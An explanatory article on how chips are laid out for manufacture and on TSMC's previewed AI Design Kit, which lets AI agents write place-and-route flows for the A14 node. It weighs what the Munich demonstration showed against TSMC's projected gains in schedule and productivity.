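# TSMC's AI Design Kit and AI agents for chip design

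## How a circuit becomes a layout that a factory can make

In November 2026 TSMC, the largest manufacturer of chips designed by other firms, previewed an AI Design Kit (ADK) that would give AI agents TSMC's knowledge of a manufacturing process, according to *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit* (Shilov, 2026). The agents would use it for physical implementation, which turns a finished logic design into a layout that a factory can make.

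Companies such as Nvidia and Apple design chips but own no chip factories, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Both sides depend on vendors of electronic design automation (EDA) software, chiefly Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, because an advanced chip contains billions of transistors, too many to draw or check by hand. The designer knows what the circuit is for and how fast it has to run. The foundry knows which shapes its machines can print and how the resulting transistors behave, both of which change with every process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. The EDA vendor has the algorithms, but they are of little use at a new node until the foundry shares the node's details.

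### From a description to a list of cells

In *OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents used commercial EDA tools to lay out ten open-source designs for TSMC's 28-nanometre node. One was a small block of logic, a 16-bit multiplier, which takes in two numbers and outputs their product a few clock cycles later.

The engineer first writes the multiplier as text in a hardware description language such as Verilog. The text specifies which values the circuit stores and how they change at each tick of the clock, but not where anything sits on the chip.

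Synthesis translates the text into a netlist, a list of standard cells and the connections between them. A standard cell is a small ready-drawn circuit, such as an inverter, an AND gate, or a flip-flop, which stores one bit and takes in a new one when the clock ticks. The cells fit side by side in rows, and most come in several strengths. Tutorial slides from OpenROAD, an open-source set of layout tools, give an example in which an output is true if either "not a, and b, and c" or "not a, and b, and not c" holds. The value of c makes no difference, so the synthesis tool reduces the expression to "not a, and b" and builds it from one inverter and one AND gate.

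The engineer chooses the cell library and writes the constraints, the most important of which is the clock period. The tool does the algebra and picks the cells. The multiplier has 342 cells and a clock period of 2.6 nanoseconds. The largest design in the same set, a version of Nvidia's open accelerator for neural networks, has almost 1.5 million cells.

### Floorplan, power, placement and wires

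Physical implementation starts from the netlist. The engineer makes a floorplan that fixes the outline of the block, the points where signals enter and leave, and the positions of any macros, which are large ready-made pieces such as memories. The tool lays out the rows for the cells and keeps them clear of the macros. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *PDAGENT-BENCH* that this step often takes a lot of manual guidance because current tools automate little of it.

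The engineer also sets the utilisation, the share of the rows that cells will fill. For the multiplier it was 55%. In *Floorplanning and Power Grid*, an exercise for a winter school in Zurich, Gürkaynak and Benini (2026) explain why a figure near 100% almost never works, even though a smaller chip costs less. The metal layers above the cells have room for only so many wires, the clock network will later need its own cells, and the tool needs free space to move connected cells closer together. Nobody can tell beforehand whether a given utilisation will work, because placement and routing are both NP-complete, meaning that no fast method is known for solving large cases exactly. The engineer has to try a value and see, which Gürkaynak and Benini give as the main reason that layout is iterative.

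The next step is to add the power grid, a mesh of wide metal stripes, usually on the top layers, that feeds the thin supply lines along each row. Those thin lines lose voltage over distance, so without the mesh, cells in the middle of a chip would get less voltage than cells at the edge and would run more slowly. The engineer chooses the stripes' width and spacing, and the tool draws them and connects them down through the layers. Wider stripes keep the voltage steadier but leave less space for signal wires.

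Placement gives each cell its position. *Place & Route* (Gürkaynak and Benini, 2026), the next exercise of the same course, describes how OpenROAD does this. The program models connected cells as attracting each other, which shortens the wires, and crowded cells as repelling each other until no region is much denser than a target set by the engineer. Many cells still overlap at that point, so a second pass moves them all onto legal sites. A low target density leaves room for wires and for the cells that later repairs will add. It also makes the chip bigger and therefore more expensive, and can make it slower because the average wire is longer.

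The clock signal needs separate treatment because it has to reach every flip-flop in the block, and a single driver could not charge so many inputs quickly. The tool builds a tree of buffers, cells that pass a signal on at full strength, from the point where the clock enters the block to the flip-flops. Each clock tick reaches some flip-flops sooner than others, and this difference in arrival time is called skew. The engineer chooses which buffers the tool may use and sets a target skew. A smaller skew generally takes more buffers. The tolerable skew depends on the clock's frequency, since one nanosecond is 1% of the clock period at 10 megahertz and 10% at 100 megahertz.

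Routing draws the remaining wires. OpenROAD first divides the area into coarse squares. For each square, it counts the tracks available on the metal layers and the wires that have to pass through. Where there are more wires than tracks, the program sends some of the wires through other squares. Detailed routing then works out the exact metal shapes. The engineer chooses which layers signals may use and studies the congestion map. If one corner is too crowded to route, the engineer often has to go back several steps and change the density target or move a memory.

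### Timing closure

Until the tool has laid out the wires in detail, every figure for the block's speed is an estimate. The tool bases its estimates first on the distances between placed cells, then on the rough routes. It can calculate resistance and capacitance from the actual metal only after detailed routing is complete.

What the tool has to establish is the same throughout. A path of cells and wires runs from one flip-flop to another. A signal leaves the first flip-flop at one tick of the clock and has to be at the second a little before the next tick, because a flip-flop needs its input to hold still for a moment before it can store it. That moment is the setup time. If the clock reaches both flip-flops at once, the time to spare, or slack, is:

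slack = clock period − setup time − path delay

For example, a block that runs at 2 gigahertz has a clock period of 500 picoseconds. If the setup time is 15 picoseconds and the delay of one path is 520 picoseconds, the slack is 500 − 15 − 520 = −35 picoseconds. The signal arrives 35 picoseconds too late, and the second flip-flop may store the wrong bit.

One way to fix this is to use a stronger cell. Suppose one gate accounts for 80 of the 520 picoseconds because it has a heavy load to charge. A version with transistors twice as wide delivers about twice the current, so it takes about 40 picoseconds. Its wider inputs put a heavier load on the gate before it at every switch, which slows that gate by, say, 4 picoseconds. The path delay is now 484 picoseconds and the slack is +1. The stronger cell also takes up more of its row and leaks roughly twice the current when idle.

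A buffer is the better repair if a long wire causes the trouble. The delay of a bare wire grows roughly with the square of its length, because a longer wire has both more resistance and more capacitance. Cutting a wire with a delay of 120 picoseconds in half leaves two wires with delays of 30 picoseconds each. If the buffer between them adds 20, the total is 80. This saves 40 picoseconds and brings the slack to +5. The buffer performs no computation, but it takes up area and draws power for as long as the chip runs. It also needs a free site near the middle of the wire. In a dense region, the tool has to move other cells to make room, which lengthens their wires.

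The designer could also get around the problem without adding cells. If the clock tick reached the second flip-flop 35 picoseconds late, this path would just pass, but the path that starts at that flip-flop would have 35 picoseconds less. Gürkaynak and Benini remark that skew is not always bad because it can help a path in this way. The designer could instead accept a clock period of 535 picoseconds, which would make the whole block run about 6.5% slower. Engineers judge a layout by its power, performance and area (PPA), and improving one usually worsens another.

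Many paths in a real block share cells, so fixing one path can break another. Timing closure is the process of repeating changes until every signal arrives in time. Li and colleagues report how the worst slack changed in Open910, a processor of about 755,000 cells with a clock period of 1,500 picoseconds. It was −50 picoseconds after placement and −9 after the clock tree was added. A round of optimisation raised it to +1, but it fell to −431 when routing replaced the estimates with real wires. Another round of optimisation raised it to +8. Cells filled 58% of the available space after placement and 73% at the end, and much of that growth presumably came from buffers and larger cells.

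Timing was easier to meet for the small multiplier. Its worst slack fell to −8 picoseconds after the clock tree was added, but ended at +251 picoseconds.

### Checks and tape-out

A layout can meet its timing and still be impossible to manufacture. The foundry's design rules specify, among other things, how narrow a wire may be and how close it may run to its neighbour. A design rule check (DRC) compares every shape in the layout with those rules and lists the violations. The layout tool clears many of them by rerouting, and the engineer decides what to do about the rest. An encryption block in the OpenLayout set went from 303 violations after routing to none after optimisation, but Open910 went only from 127 to 125.

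Signoff is the final round of tests on the finished layout. OpenROAD's list of final steps includes extraction of the wires' resistance and capacitance, a last timing analysis and a last physical verification. It also includes metal fill, which is dummy metal that makes the layers easier to manufacture. Commercial projects also check that the layout still matches the netlist, that the supply voltage stays high enough across the chip, and that no wire carries so much current that its metal will wear away. Engineers use the tools' results to decide whether a problem needs a small local change, such as resizing one cell, or a return to an earlier step.

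The next step is tape-out, when the designer sends the layout file to the foundry, which uses it to make the masks for printing the chip. An error found after tape-out usually means new masks and a delay of months, which partly explains why so much checking is done beforehand.

### What the foundry supplies

The tools get their information about a node from the process design kit (PDK), the foundry's set of files for that node. Foundries mostly keep these files confidential, but the Zurich course uses an open kit from IHP, a German research institute, so anyone can look at the files. One file defines the metal layers, the connections between layers and the spacing rules. The accompanying library files describe each standard cell in several ways: its outline and pin locations for the placement tool, its delays and power for the timing tool, its logical function for the simulator, and its full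 geometry for the final layout file. A PDK also contains models of the individual transistors and the rules in the format DRC software reads.

The timing data come in sets called corners, because chips from one factory are not all equally fast. The course loads one set for a typical chip and one for a fast chip. It includes the fast set because a signal can also cause an error by arriving too early, before a flip-flop has safely stored the previous value.

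An engineer can learn from all this what the node allows, but less about how to produce a good layout. For that, the foundry offers a reference flow, which is a tested sequence of tool steps and settings. In April 2026, TSMC's reference flows included one for its A16 node that covers synthesis, placement and routing, with variants for mobile chips and high-performance computing. Others were for stacked chips and for moving analogue circuits from an older node to a newer one.

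TSMC also certifies the tools by category, such as place and route, timing, DRC and extraction, so a vendor may hold a certificate in one category but not another. James (2025), in *EDA Companies Throw Support Behind TSMC's New A14 Process*, describes this as settled practice at TSMC, which did the same at N7, N5 and N3.

TSMC runs this cooperation through the Open Innovation Platform (OIP), which it set up in 2008, according to Arm's *TSMC Open Innovation Platform Updates*. Besides EDA vendors, its members include suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks and firms that do design work for hire. Aveek Sarkar, who manages these alliances for TSMC, says OIP has more than 90 members in six alliances in Design & Reuse's *Inside TSMC's Evolving Design Ecosystem*, an interview from September 2026. The EDA alliance had 13 members that April. Every year TSMC holds a series of OIP events where it and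 its partners present new tools and flows to customers. The company previewed the ADK at the European workshop, which TSMC's *Global OIP Ecosystem Events* lists for 24 November in Munich.

### Why the scripts take weeks

Engineers direct the tools with scripts, most often in a language called Tcl. A script loads the files, sets the options, runs each step in order and saves the results. Engineers can start from a reference flow, but they still have to adapt the scripts to the particular chip. Guyot (2026), in *Comment TSMC compte utiliser des agents IA pour concevoir plus vite*, and Faisal (2026), in *TSMC Unveils an AI Design Kit That Lets AI Agents Design Chips*, write that this work can take weeks.

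Part of the difficulty is choosing safety factors. The timing tool multiplies the calculated delays by these factors because no two transistors come out of a factory exactly alike. A sample task in OpenLayout sets the factor for late data signals at 1.081. This would raise the delay of the path in the worked example from 520 to 562 picoseconds, reducing its slack from −35 to −77 picoseconds. If the factor is too small, some of the finished chips may fail, but if it is too large, the tool will use area and power on unnecessary repairs. The right value depends on the process, and the foundry is in the best position to know it.

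Engineers choose other settings from experience. OpenROAD can thin out the cells where it predicts congestion, and the engineer chooses how early in placement this starts. If it starts too early, the placement may never settle. Gürkaynak and Benini say that in their experience values up to 0.6 are fine, but that this may well depend on the design.

A run through the whole flow takes a few minutes on their teaching chip but can take hours on a large one. Because the steps depend on one another, a poor choice in the floorplan may not show up until routing, late in the run. If each attempt takes a night, ten attempts take two working weeks. Scripts from the last chip help because one generation of a processor tends to look much like the one before, but a new node brings new rules and numbers.

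### The agent's loop

An agent here is a language model that takes over the engineer's side of the cycle. It plans a step, writes the script, runs the EDA tool, then reads the tool's report and revises the plan. Li and colleagues describe this loop in PDAGENT-BENCH as state (the constraints and latest reports), action (the script) and feedback (the new reports). The EDA tool still computes the positions, wires and delays.

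For the late path above, an agent would find the −35 in the timing report and look for the gate or wire that contributes most of the delay. It would then issue a command to resize the gate or insert a buffer, run the timing analysis again, and check the area report to see how much area the repair added. A fixed script could do some of this too, but its writer has to foresee each case, whereas an agent can respond to an error message that nobody planned for.

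OpenLayout splits the loop among five agents. A planner divides the job into steps and relays all messages, a worker runs the tool, an analyser condenses the long reports into a few figures, a debugger investigates failures, and an optimiser adjusts settings. The system allows at most two retries for a faulty command, four for a poor setting and two for going back to an earlier stage. If small changes stop helping, the optimiser saves the design, tries several larger changes from that point, such as rearranging the memories, and continues from the result that scores best on a weighted sum of the measurements. A complete layout took 53 exchanges with the tools on average.

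The quality of these choices depends on what the agent knows about the node and the tool. Li and colleagues gave their agents a folder of notes for each combination of node and tool, such as TSMC's 28-nanometre node with Cadence's layout tool. Each folder contained sample scripts, advice on settings, and known faults with their fixes. These notes came from experienced engineers and researchers, whereas with the ADK they would come from TSMC.

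## What TSMC showed

TSMC introduced the ADK in September 2026 and previewed it in Munich two months later. It introduced the kit in the interview with Aveek Sarkar, who held senior posts at Synopsys and Ansys before he joined TSMC, according to SEMICON Taiwan's *Mr. Aveek Sarkar*. Design & Reuse reposted the interview on 28 September, five days after TSMC held its North American OIP forum in Santa Clara. The forum's theme was "Expanding AI with Leadership Ecosystem", according to imec's *2026 TSMC North America OIP Ecosystem Forum*. One of the interview questions also uses the phrase "Leadership Ecosystem", so TSMC probably meant the interview to accompany the forum. In November the forum series moved on to Tokyo, Hsinchu, Beijing and finally Munich.

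TSMC lists the Munich event for 24 November in both its calendar and its OIP schedule, so the two later dates that Faisal gives are probably wrong. Faisal's article on the kit gives 27 November. A day earlier, Faisal (2026), in *TSMC Opens Its 1.4nm A14 Chip Node for Design*, had given 26 November. Faisal may have mistaken the dates of two Tom's Hardware articles for the date of the event. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*, covered the manufacturing process on 26 November, and Shilov covered the kit on 27 November.

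TSMC issued no separate press release for Munich, so the public account of the preview comes from reporters. Most of the detail is in Faisal's article on the kit, published by Paktechstan, a small technology site. Other reports support its outline. *TSMC Europe OIP 2026* (Schilling, 2026), on the German site Hardwareluxx, lists AI agents for chip design among the event's topics. Guyot writes that TSMC showed how customers could hand the scripts for placing and routing 1.4-nanometre chips to an agent, and Shilov describes the kit as agentic AI with the foundry's expertise. The names of the agents and the plan for a larger system come only from Faisal. His article makes at least one more mistake, describing version 0.9 of the A14 PDK as still to come although he had reported its release the day before.

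### What the kit contains

According to Faisal, the kit contains technical information about the manufacturing process, guidelines for implementation and design methods, all in a form that an agent can use directly. The first node it supports is A14, which follows TSMC's 2-nanometre generation. Customers would still need the PDK and would use the kit in addition to it.

The PDK specifies which shapes the foundry can print and how each cell behaves, for use by EDA tools. The ADK would contain guidance for an agent on how to get a good layout within those limits.

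A14's new standard cells illustrate why an agent would need such advice. *台積電1.4奈米開放設計 2028量產* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes two special types. Boost Cells are small and fast, and designers can put them on the paths that limit the clock speed. Low-power cells have narrower nanosheets, the thin strips of silicon that carry a transistor's current, and suit logic that has time to spare. The PDK would list the delay, size and power of every cell. An agent could work out from these figures that one Boost Cell would fix the path in the earlier example that was 35 picoseconds late.

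The harder decision is how freely to use Boost Cells. If a Boost Cell draws twice the power of an ordinary cell, using Boost Cells in 2% of positions raises the power of the block's cells by about 2%. Using them in 30% of positions raises it by about 30%, and much of the increase goes to paths that were already fast enough. The tool could use Boost Cells from the start of placement or save them for paths that are still late after routing. An agent could try both, at several hours a run, or follow advice from TSMC, whose engineers have presumably tried both already. The kit's guidelines may cover this choice, but that is a guess, because TSMC does not appear to have published any part of the kit.

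A reference flow also contains some of the foundry's advice, but an engineer adapting its scripts to a new chip does not always know why TSMC chose a particular setting. An agent that also had TSMC's reasons could in principle adapt the scripts.

| | PDK | Reference flow | ADK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Design rules, cell data, transistor models | Tested tool steps and settings | Process information, guidelines, methods |
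| Main user | EDA tools | Engineers | AI agents |
| Help with a late path | Delay and power of each possible replacement cell | A standard repair step with preset options | Advice on which repair suits the node and the design |

The last row is an illustration based on what each package is for.

### The demonstration

The demonstration was about writing the scripts for place and route, the work that can take engineers weeks.

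It starts with a request in ordinary language. A customer might ask for a flow that lays out a certain processor core on A14 at 3 gigahertz and saves power wherever the clock speed allows. The request goes to an EDA agent, which an EDA vendor has built around its own tools. Faisal names Cadence's InnoStack and Synopsys's Implementation Agent as examples, so it is unclear whether TSMC ran one of them or both.

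The agent has two other inputs, a large language model and the ADK. The language model interprets the request and writes commands. Foundries keep the details of processes like A14 confidential, so a general model has had little chance to learn them. The ADK supplies those details. The vendor's agent connects the model to the layout tool and is built to handle that tool's commands and reports.

The output is what Faisal calls a "qualified" reference flow for automatic placement and routing on A14. Such a flow would contain the commands and settings for every step from the floorplan to the checks. With the ADK, the safety factors for the timing analysis could come from TSMC itself.

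A flow is only a set of instructions for the layout tool, and running it may give poor results, as when routing undid the timing of the Open910 processor. An agent that writes good scripts on the first attempt saves time before the first run. It saves less of the time spent on timing closure afterwards, unless better settings prevent a problem.

"Qualified" could mean several things. TSMC normally validates a flow by running it on a real design and checking the results. If the agent's flow went through the same process, the label is some evidence that it works. The evidence would be much weaker if the agent had only combined settings that TSMC had approved one by one, because settings that work separately can conflict. For instance, wide power stripes and a high cell density may each be acceptable, but together they can leave too little room for the signal wires.

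The agent may also have had much of the answer beforehand. By the time of the Munich event, TSMC had validated complete A14 flows from Cadence and Synopsys on an Arm processor core. If the ADK contains those flows, or something close to them, the agent could have produced a working reference flow mostly by copying. That would still be useful, because it would save an engineer from searching through manuals. But the slow part of the job is adapting a flow to an unfamiliar chip, with its own memories, clock speeds and crowded areas. A convincing demonstration would use such a chip and compare the agent's flow with one that experienced engineers had written. TSMC presented no such comparison in Munich, and no measured gains in PPA or development time.

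### The proposed team of agents

For larger projects, TSMC proposes an orchestration agent that divides the work among specialist agents. Faisal says these would diagnose the design, build the power grid, close timing, fix design-rule violations and relieve congestion. The system would also change the tools' settings between runs. TSMC demonstrated the single agent that writes a flow, but presented this larger system only as a proposal.

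The table shows what each specialist would have to deal with. The tasks come from TSMC's proposal, and the repairs and side effects are the usual ones in physical implementation.

| Task | Problem | Usual repair | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostics | A report lists thousands of failures with a few common causes | Trace the failures to a cell, a wire or the floorplan | A wrong diagnosis costs a whole run |
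| Power grid | Voltage drops too far in the middle of the block | Widen the stripes or add more of them | Fewer tracks for signal wires |
| Timing closure | A signal arrives too late | Use stronger cells or add buffers | More area and power, less free space |
| Design rules | Two wires run too close together | Reroute one of them | A longer wire and a later signal |
| Congestion | More wires than tracks in one region | Spread the cells out or move a memory | Longer wires and later signals |

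The orchestration agent is needed because fixes have side effects, so each specialist agent can do its job correctly without bringing the block closer to being finished. Suppose the timing agent repairs the late path from the earlier example with a buffer, which brings its slack to +5 picoseconds. The new buffer, along with hundreds like it, overcrowds the region. The congestion agent then spreads the cells out, which lengthens the wires and adds 12 picoseconds to the path's delay. The slack falls to −7 picoseconds, so the timing agent adds another buffer and the region fills up again.

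An orchestration agent with access to both sets of results could detect the cycle. It could then instruct the congestion agent to leave certain paths alone, or identify the underlying problem as a memory blocking the direct route and go back to the floorplan. Going back discards hours of finished work, and a specialist agent that handles only timing or only congestion has no basis for suggesting it.

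OpenLayout divides the work among its agents by activity, such as running the tool or reading its reports, whereas TSMC's specialists would each handle one type of problem, from reading the report to making the repair. TSMC's approach could make it easier to give each agent only the guidelines it needs. The timing agent, for example, wouldn't need the rules on power stripes, and a language model is less likely to overlook something in a shorter set of instructions. But more of the difficult decisions would involve more than one specialist's area, so the orchestration agent would have to make them.

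The orchestration agent would run at the customer's own site, probably for confidentiality. It would handle information from TSMC's PDK and the customer's netlist, which may be the customer's most valuable secret. Running the agent on site would mean the customer didn't have to send its design to TSMC or an EDA vendor. But if the language model ran elsewhere, every report the agent passed to it would still leave the site.

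### What the kit does not cover

The ADK covers only physical implementation. It would not help an engineer decide how many cores a processor should have or write the Verilog that describes them. It also would not verify that the logic does what the designer intended, which is a separate job from checking that a layout is fast enough and follows the design rules.

Customers would still need conventional EDA software from Cadence, Synopsys or Siemens, because the agent relies on those tools for the calculations. Using separate tools also offers some protection against the model's mistakes. If an agent invents a minimum spacing that is too small, the DRC should catch the violation, because it takes its rules from the PDK, not the agent.

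The checks catch some mistakes better than others. If an agent sets the safety factor for timing analysis too low, the timing report will still be clean, because the tool uses the factor it is given. A layout with far too many Boost Cells will pass every geometric check but waste power. Someone has to review the settings as well as the reports, unless TSMC prevents agents from changing the critical values.

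According to Faisal, TSMC has not yet shown agents handling a whole project on their own, from specification to tape-out. In the flow it demonstrated, a person wrote the request. For a real chip, people would also supply the netlist and constraints, settle conflicts between speed and power, and decide when the layout was good enough to pay for the masks.

The preview demonstrated only digital place and route, whereas Sarkar's projections for the kit in his interview also include analogue and radio-frequency design. Analogue designers usually draw their layouts with much more manual control, so success with digital blocks would be weak evidence of how well the kit works for them.

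### What TSMC has not made public

TSMC gave no date for the kit's commercial release. It has said the kit is only for its own processes, which affects how easily a customer could move to another foundry. It does not appear to have published the kit's format, how a language model reads it, or the names of the models in the demonstration.

The kit's behavior would depend a good deal on its format. The simplest option is a set of documents that the agent puts into the model's prompt. This works with almost any model, but a model may miss one rule among thousands, and long prompts make every step slower and more expensive. A searchable collection would keep prompts short because the agent would look up only the passages about its current problem. But the search may miss the right passage, for example if a report describes a fault in different words from the guideline.

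TSMC could also supply small programs for the agent to call. One might take a voltage and a temperature and return the correct safety factor for the timing analysis. The answer would be exact every time, but only for questions TSMC had foreseen. TSMC seems likely to combine programs for the numbers with text for the advice.

Faisal lists the language model and the ADK as separate inputs, which suggests that the kit is not itself a model trained on TSMC's process knowledge. With a separate kit, customers could switch to a better model without waiting for TSMC to train a new one. But if the guidelines are in plain text, whoever operates the model could in principle read them, and they contain knowledge that TSMC would not want a rival foundry to have. TSMC might therefore restrict which models customers may use, or require them to run the models on their own computers.

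It is also unclear whether the agent could do this routinely, because the size of the design, the number of attempts and the amount of help from engineers are missing. Producing a working flow for a whole processor on the first attempt would be much stronger evidence than producing one for a small block on the tenth.

### A14 and its schedule

TSMC unveiled its A14 node in April 2025. In Munich, it announced that version 0.9 of the node's PDK was ready and that customers could start designing chips. Shilov says a 0.9 release means the process is generally ready for design and production, and 黃 writes that the industry considers this version mature enough for formal design work. TSMC plans risk production, an early stage in which customers accept that the process may still have problems, for the second half of 2027, and volume production for the second half of 2028.

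EDA vendors had access to version 0.9 before the Munich event. By 1 October, Synopsys had passed TSMC's certification for it in all 13 tool categories, Cadence in 12 and Siemens in 5. Siemens expected to finish another certification by the end of the year, for transistor-level checks of voltage drop and wire wear. The complete flows for the node from Cadence and Synopsys cover synthesis, physical implementation, and the electrical and physical checks at signoff, according to 快科技's *台积电1.4nm制程取得重大进展！客户可以开始设计芯片了* (2026), a Chinese news report. TSMC validated both on Arm's Cortex-A725 core. A complete Siemens flow will follow. The two agents that Faisal names for the ADK also come from Cadence and Synopsys.

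At least one customer had started earlier. TechNews' *日本 Socionext 攜手台積電 A14 製程，開發 AI 資料中心晶片訂 9 月完成設計定案* (2026) reported in July that Socionext, a Japanese company that designs custom chips, planned to tape out an A14 chip for AI data centres in September. Socionext's engineers must have done most of the design work before the Munich announcement, probably with an earlier version of the PDK. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in October that A14 had attracted more customer activity than the 2-nanometre node had at the same stage.

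TSMC expects A14 to run 14% faster than N2P at the same power, or to use 23% less power at the same speed. Both figures compare A14 with a version of N2P that already lets designers mix different types of cell. TSMC puts the gain in energy efficiency over the basic version of N2P at 50%, whereas a 23% cut in power is a gain of only about 30% (1 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 1.3). The gap suggests that a sizeable part of the benefit depends on choosing the right cells, one of the decisions an agent would have to make.

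Only some of the kit's advice is likely to carry over to later versions of the process. Customers can move an A14 design to A13, due for volume production in the second half of 2029, and shrink the chip by about 6% without changing the design flow, so a flow that an agent wrote for A14 should still work. To gain another 5% or so in energy efficiency, customers would have to redesign the lowest metal layer, adjust the shapes of the transistors' active areas and adopt a new type of cell. An agent would need new guidelines for these changes. TSMC also plans a 2029 variant of A14 that delivers power from the back of the chip, according to Faisal. This removes most of the competition between power stripes and signal wires, so advice about the original A14's power grid would mostly no longer apply.

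The PDK may also change before it reaches version 1.0. If TSMC changed a spacing rule or a cell's timing, it would have to update the ADK at the same time, or agents would plan with old values while the tools checked against new ones.

The first A14 customers may have to start their projects without the kit. Sarkar says a chip project typically takes about 18 months, so one that began in December 2026 would end in June 2028, just before volume production starts. Companies that want to be among the first on the node therefore have to begin at about the time of the Munich preview.

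## What TSMC's productivity figures would require

TSMC projects that the ADK could cut a typical chip project from the 18 months Sarkar gives to 12 months or less. It also expects the kit to make digital design three to five times as productive, and analogue and radio-frequency design up to six times as productive. Faisal traces these figures to Sarkar's September interview and calls them projections, not measured results.

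No customer could have tested the schedule figure on a complete A14 project. Shilov reported the release of version 0.9 of the PDK two months after the interview, and even a 12-month project started that day would not finish until November 2027. Socionext's A14 chip came too early to serve as a test. TSMC has not explained how it arrived at the numbers. It may have tried the kit on single tasks or older nodes and extrapolated.

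TSMC also has not made clear what it is comparing the kit with. If the baseline is an engineer who writes scripts by hand, part of the gain would come from the language model and the EDA vendor's agent. To isolate the kit's contribution, TSMC would have to give the same agent the same design twice, once with the ADK and once with only the PDK and the vendor's manuals.

### More rules and more cells

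TSMC says the kit is needed because chips have become too complicated for the usual methods. As evidence, it cites the growth in the number of design rules since N5, a node from 2020.

| Node | Design rules (N5 = 1) | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| N5 | 1.0 | – |
| N3P | 2.3 | 130% |
| N2P | 3.1 | 35% |
| A14 | 3.6 | 16% |

The last column, calculated from TSMC's figures, shows that most of the growth in rules came before A14. A team that has just finished an N2P chip would find about 16% more rules on A14 (3.6 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 1.16), while a team coming straight from N5 would face the whole increase. The kit could therefore be more useful to a company that skips nodes.

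The number of rules is only a rough guide to the amount of work. The router follows most of them without help and the DRC checks them all, so doubling the rules does not double the engineer's hours. But rules can conflict, as when moving a wire to satisfy one breaks another, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of rules. A14 has about 13 times as many possible pairs as N5 and 35% more than N2P. Most of those pairs never apply at the same spot on a chip, so difficulty probably increases a good deal less than that.

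TSMC also says that standard cell counts have grown 4.6 times since N5, which presumably refers to the number of different cells in the library, not the number on a chip. If a designer could choose from 10 versions of a certain gate on N5 and now has 46, the number of combinations for a path with three such gates rises from 1,000 to about 97,000. Layout tools narrow the choice using estimates of delay and power, but somebody still has to limit which cells the tools can use, as with A14's Boost Cells. The foundry's advice would help with that, so the growth in cells is a better argument for the kit than the growth in rules.

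### How much of a project the agents would have to speed up

The schedule claim depends on how much of a project the agents can affect. If they speed up a share *f* of the 18 months by a factor of *s*, that part shrinks from 18*f* months to 18*f*/*s*, and the rest takes as long as before:

new length = 18 × (1 − f + f/s) months

To reach 12 months, the project has to be a third shorter, so f × (1 − 1/s) has to equal one third. With *s* at 3, the bottom of TSMC's range for digital design, *f* has to be 50%, and the agents turn nine months of work into three. With *s* at 5, *f* has to be about 42%, and the agents turn seven and a half months of work into one and a half.

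The table gives the length of the project, in months, for smaller shares too.

| Share of the project sped up | Three times as fast | Five times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.6 | 15.1 | 14.4 |
| 30% | 14.4 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| 40% | 13.2 | 12.2 | 10.8 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 10.8 | 9.0 |

Computer scientists call this arithmetic Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a program can run when only part of it benefits from extra processors. Even agents that worked instantly would have to handle a third of the project to shorten it to 12 months. Extra speed also soon helps less. If the agents affect 30% of the project, making that part five times as fast instead of three saves about three more weeks.

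### Output per engineer and elapsed time

The calculation treats TSMC's three- to fivefold gain as a gain in speed, but TSMC describes it as a gain in productivity, which normally means output per engineer. The two can differ a lot in chip design because so much of the design time is spent waiting for tools.

Suppose one attempt at a layout takes an engineer four hours of reading reports and editing scripts, then an eight-hour tool run. If an agent reduces the engineer's part to one hour, the engineer can handle four times as many attempts. But each attempt still takes nine hours instead of 12, which is only a third faster. A whole project that sped up by that much would take 13.5 months.

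Elapsed time could fall by more in other circumstances. A run that ends at two in the morning normally waits until an engineer arrives, so a team may manage only one attempt a day. An agent could read the reports immediately and start the next run, which would allow almost three attempts in 24 hours. The company would have to trust the agent to decide overnight, and a bad decision would waste the next run. An agent could also try several settings at the same time, given enough computers and software licences.

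A customer could use the gain to give each engineer four blocks instead of one with the same deadline, or to let the agents keep trying until they find a layout that uses less power. TSMC could then be right about productivity even if projects still took 18 months.

The sixfold figure for analogue and radio-frequency design is even harder to convert into months saved. It is a best case, stated as "up to" sixfold, and faster work on these circuits brings the tape-out forward only if they are holding up the rest of the chip.

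### Where the time goes

Functional verification, the work of checking that a chip's logic does what its designers intended, takes roughly half of project time, and most projects are behind schedule, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). The study, a survey by Siemens EDA and the Wilson Research Group, is the best recent evidence on how projects spend their time. Of its 604 participants, 320 worked on chips with a fixed design, the kind that TSMC's customers would make on A14, and 284 worked on FPGAs, chips that a customer can reconfigure after manufacture.

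If verification takes nine of the 18 months, all the other work takes nine. Tripling the speed of physical implementation would cut the project to 12 months only if that stage now takes all nine, which leaves no time to plan the chip or write its Verilog. At five times the speed, the stage would have to take seven and a half months now, leaving six weeks for that work. A more realistic guess might be that layout takes half of the nine months, or four and a half. The project would then take 15 months at three times the speed and 14.4 at five times. Saving three months would matter to a company trying to be first on a new node, but it is only half the saving TSMC projects.

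In practice the two kinds of work overlap, but the formula treats them as sequential. Engineers start laying out early versions of a block while others are still looking for errors in its logic. Layout can therefore take up more than half of the schedule, but speeding it up saves less time than the formula suggests.

For example, suppose that layout starts after month 9 and ends with the tape-out in month 18, and that verification ends in month 14. Layout takes half of the project, which is the share the formula requires if layout becomes three times as fast. At that speed, layout would finish in month 12, but the team could not safely tape out then, because fixing an error found in month 13 would change the netlist. The earliest safe tape-out would be in month 14, so the project would save four months instead of six.

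AI could also shorten verification. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of participants use AI for verification beyond trials or pilot projects, mostly to find the causes of failures, write tests and analyse how much of the design the tests cover. Only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated across their verification work, so many teams probably have more to gain.

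Modest gains in verification would be enough. If layout takes 30% of an 18-month project and becomes three times as fast, it saves 3.6 months. If verification takes half of the project, it would have to shrink from nine months to 6.6 to save the other 2.4 months needed to finish in 12, which means working about 1.4 times as fast. This again ignores the overlap. A 12-month project looks much more plausible under these assumptions, but the ADK would not be responsible for the faster verification.

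TSMC may have had this wider use of AI in mind. In 2024, TSMC's *Advancing 3D IC Design for AI Innovation* described work with partners on language models that write and debug the code describing a chip's logic, and on models that help with flow scripts. Sarkar's 12-month figure may be based on having this kind of help throughout a project. If so, it is a forecast about AI in chip design, and the kit accounts for only part of it.

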